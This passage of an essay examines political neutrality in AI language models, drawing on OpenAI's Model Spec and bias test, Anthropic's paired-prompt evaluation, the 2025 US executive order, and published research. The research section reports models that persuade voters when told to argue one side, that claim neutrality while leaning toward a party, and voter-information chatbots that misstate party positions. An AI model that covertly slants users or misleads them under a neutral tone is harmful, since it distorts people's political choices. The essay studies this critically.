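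Someone who believes in moral facts may answer that the weights could be honest estimates of how likely each theory is to be true, which would make them epistemic, like a chemist's beliefs about crystals. But a chemist can test those beliefs by growing another crystal, while nobody knows what observation would lead followers of the two theories to the same weights.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to describe the significant views on contested moral and political questions without taking a stance. But it also tells them not to present violations of fundamental human rights as morally contested, and it names genocide and slavery as subjects on which they should give a clear answer. Separately, it lists genocide, torture and crimes against humanity among the harms that the models should never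 help anyone commit.

Of the five senses of neutrality, OpenAI's approach mainly fits neutrality in output, with an exception for grave wrongs. OpenAI also tells its models not to pursue objectives of their own, which is close to neutrality in goal. It doesn't claim neutrality in design, and its stated reasons for the document include preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational damage.

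Users can turn off the neutrality rule. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which OpenAI allows users and developers to override. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided speech in favour of the statue.

OpenAI also promises that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country won't override these rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". If a dictator made it a crime to call his father a murderer, the exception might apply, although OpenAI says it will be open about significant changes of this kind. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's summaries of the updates mention new principles for teenagers and clearer instructions on false premises, but no change to the rules on political neutrality.

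In October 2025 the company published a test of how well its models follow those rules. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. One version of the question about the Mexican border asks what role it plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while another begins "Our country is being invaded". A model then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults:

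- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side and leaving out others;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

This test combines neutrality in output with neutrality in treatment, because a model should give equally good coverage however the user slants the question. It exempts answers that rely on web searches and cases in which the user asks for only one side. The rule about coverage also applies only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". The admirers of the dictator would want to know who decides which viewpoints are legitimate. In this test, OpenAI decided by writing reference answers as examples of objectivity, though even those answers didn't get a perfect score of zero.

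The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. All the models showed little bias on calm questions and more on heated ones, and heated liberal questions produced more bias than heated conservative ones. OpenAI retired both GPT-5 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, so these scores don't describe the current product.

### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposite sides, such as one to explain why the Democrats' approach to health care is better and one to explain why the Republicans' is. Another model compares the two answers. If one request gets three careful paragraphs and the other gets a short list with warnings, the pair fails. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

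| Model | Pairs rated even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The top four are too close for their order to mean much. The test measures whether a model treats both sides alike, so a model can pass by writing an equally fierce speech for each side. Anthropic therefore also measured how often a model acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%.

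The result depends partly on which model does the grading. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Two graders can thus judge even-handedness by different standards.

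Anthropic's test covers only the requests that Anthropic chose to pair. The pairs come from American politics, and nobody would think of pairing a request to condemn the Katyn shootings with a request to praise them. In its January 2026 document on Claude's intended character, Anthropic asks the model not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but limits this to questions on which reasonable and informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. As in Rawls, the word "reasonable" restricts which disagreements call for neutrality.

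### The American government's rule

On 23 July 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first when users ask for facts, and to indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers mustn't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user has asked for them or can easily find out about them.

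The rule on neutral design concerns what developers intend, so an unintended slant from the training data doesn't obviously break it. A slant that the developer discloses doesn't break it either. The order covers only what the federal government buys, and it allows exceptions for national security systems.

The order gives "diversity, equity and inclusion" as its example of a dogma and gives none from the right. Many Americans support such programmes and many oppose them, so the government was taking a side while asking its suppliers not to. Defenders of the order can reply that the government was responding to actual failures. The order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including America's founders, when users asked for pictures of them. This was a mistake whatever one thinks of diversity programmes, but a rule about historical accuracy would have been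 enough to forbid it.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write both principles into their contracts. Suppliers were to provide documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and a way for users to report bad answers. An agency that wants to know more can ask about system prompts and tests for bias. In practice, much of the demand for neutrality has become a demand for disclosure, which an official can check more easily.

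### Do the rules reduce bias or hide it?

The best evidence for neutrality rules comes from research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business. Users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, but with a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave answers that users considered more neutral and trusted more.

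Rules against deliberate slanting may matter most. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy with a model. The model moved people's attitudes by more than 10 percentage points, compared with an ordinary conversation, when it was told to argue for one side, but the researchers detected no persuasive effect without that instruction. A company that doesn't secretly instruct its chatbot to promote a political side has therefore avoided the largest known danger, even if its model still leans one way.

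The case against the rules is that a model can learn to sound neutral without being neutral. In *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek V3 about 38 political statements before the German election of 2025. It replied that it was neutral, because an AI can't give personal opinions. When they added "Assume the role of a voter", its answers agreed with the centre-left SPD 86% of the time and with the right-wing AfD 25%. Playing a voter isn't the same as having an opinion, but the same tendency might also influence which arguments the model selects when it claims to be neutral.

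Averages can hide a slant too. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with American politicians, judges and voters. Most of the models looked moderate overall, but a single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on some topics and to the right of committed Republicans on others. A buyer who saw only an overall score near the middle would be reassured, when they ought to be worried about both slants. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show any political bias, but this figure has a similar weakness because most of those answers are about things like recipes and code, as the company partly acknowledges.

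A neutral tone may even make mistakes harder to notice. Dormuth and colleagues also tested two chatbots presented as giving German voters neutral or objective information about the parties. They compared the chatbots' answers with the positions the parties had given to an official voting guide. Wahl.Chat's answers differed in 25% of cases, and WAHLWEISE's in more than half. The liberal FDP, for example, had agreed that people should still be allowed to install heating that runs entirely on fossil fuels. Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's enthusiasm for climate-friendly technology that it was probably against this. The answer contained no opinion or loaded words, but it could have lost the party a vote.

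These findings are a reason to check neutral-sounding answers against the facts, but not to give up the rules. The tests still can't detect a bad decision about which questions to treat as settled. If a developer treats the dictator's killings as an open question, her model can present both sides impeccably and get an excellent score. She could at least publish a list of the questions she treats as settled, so that people who disagree know what to argue about.
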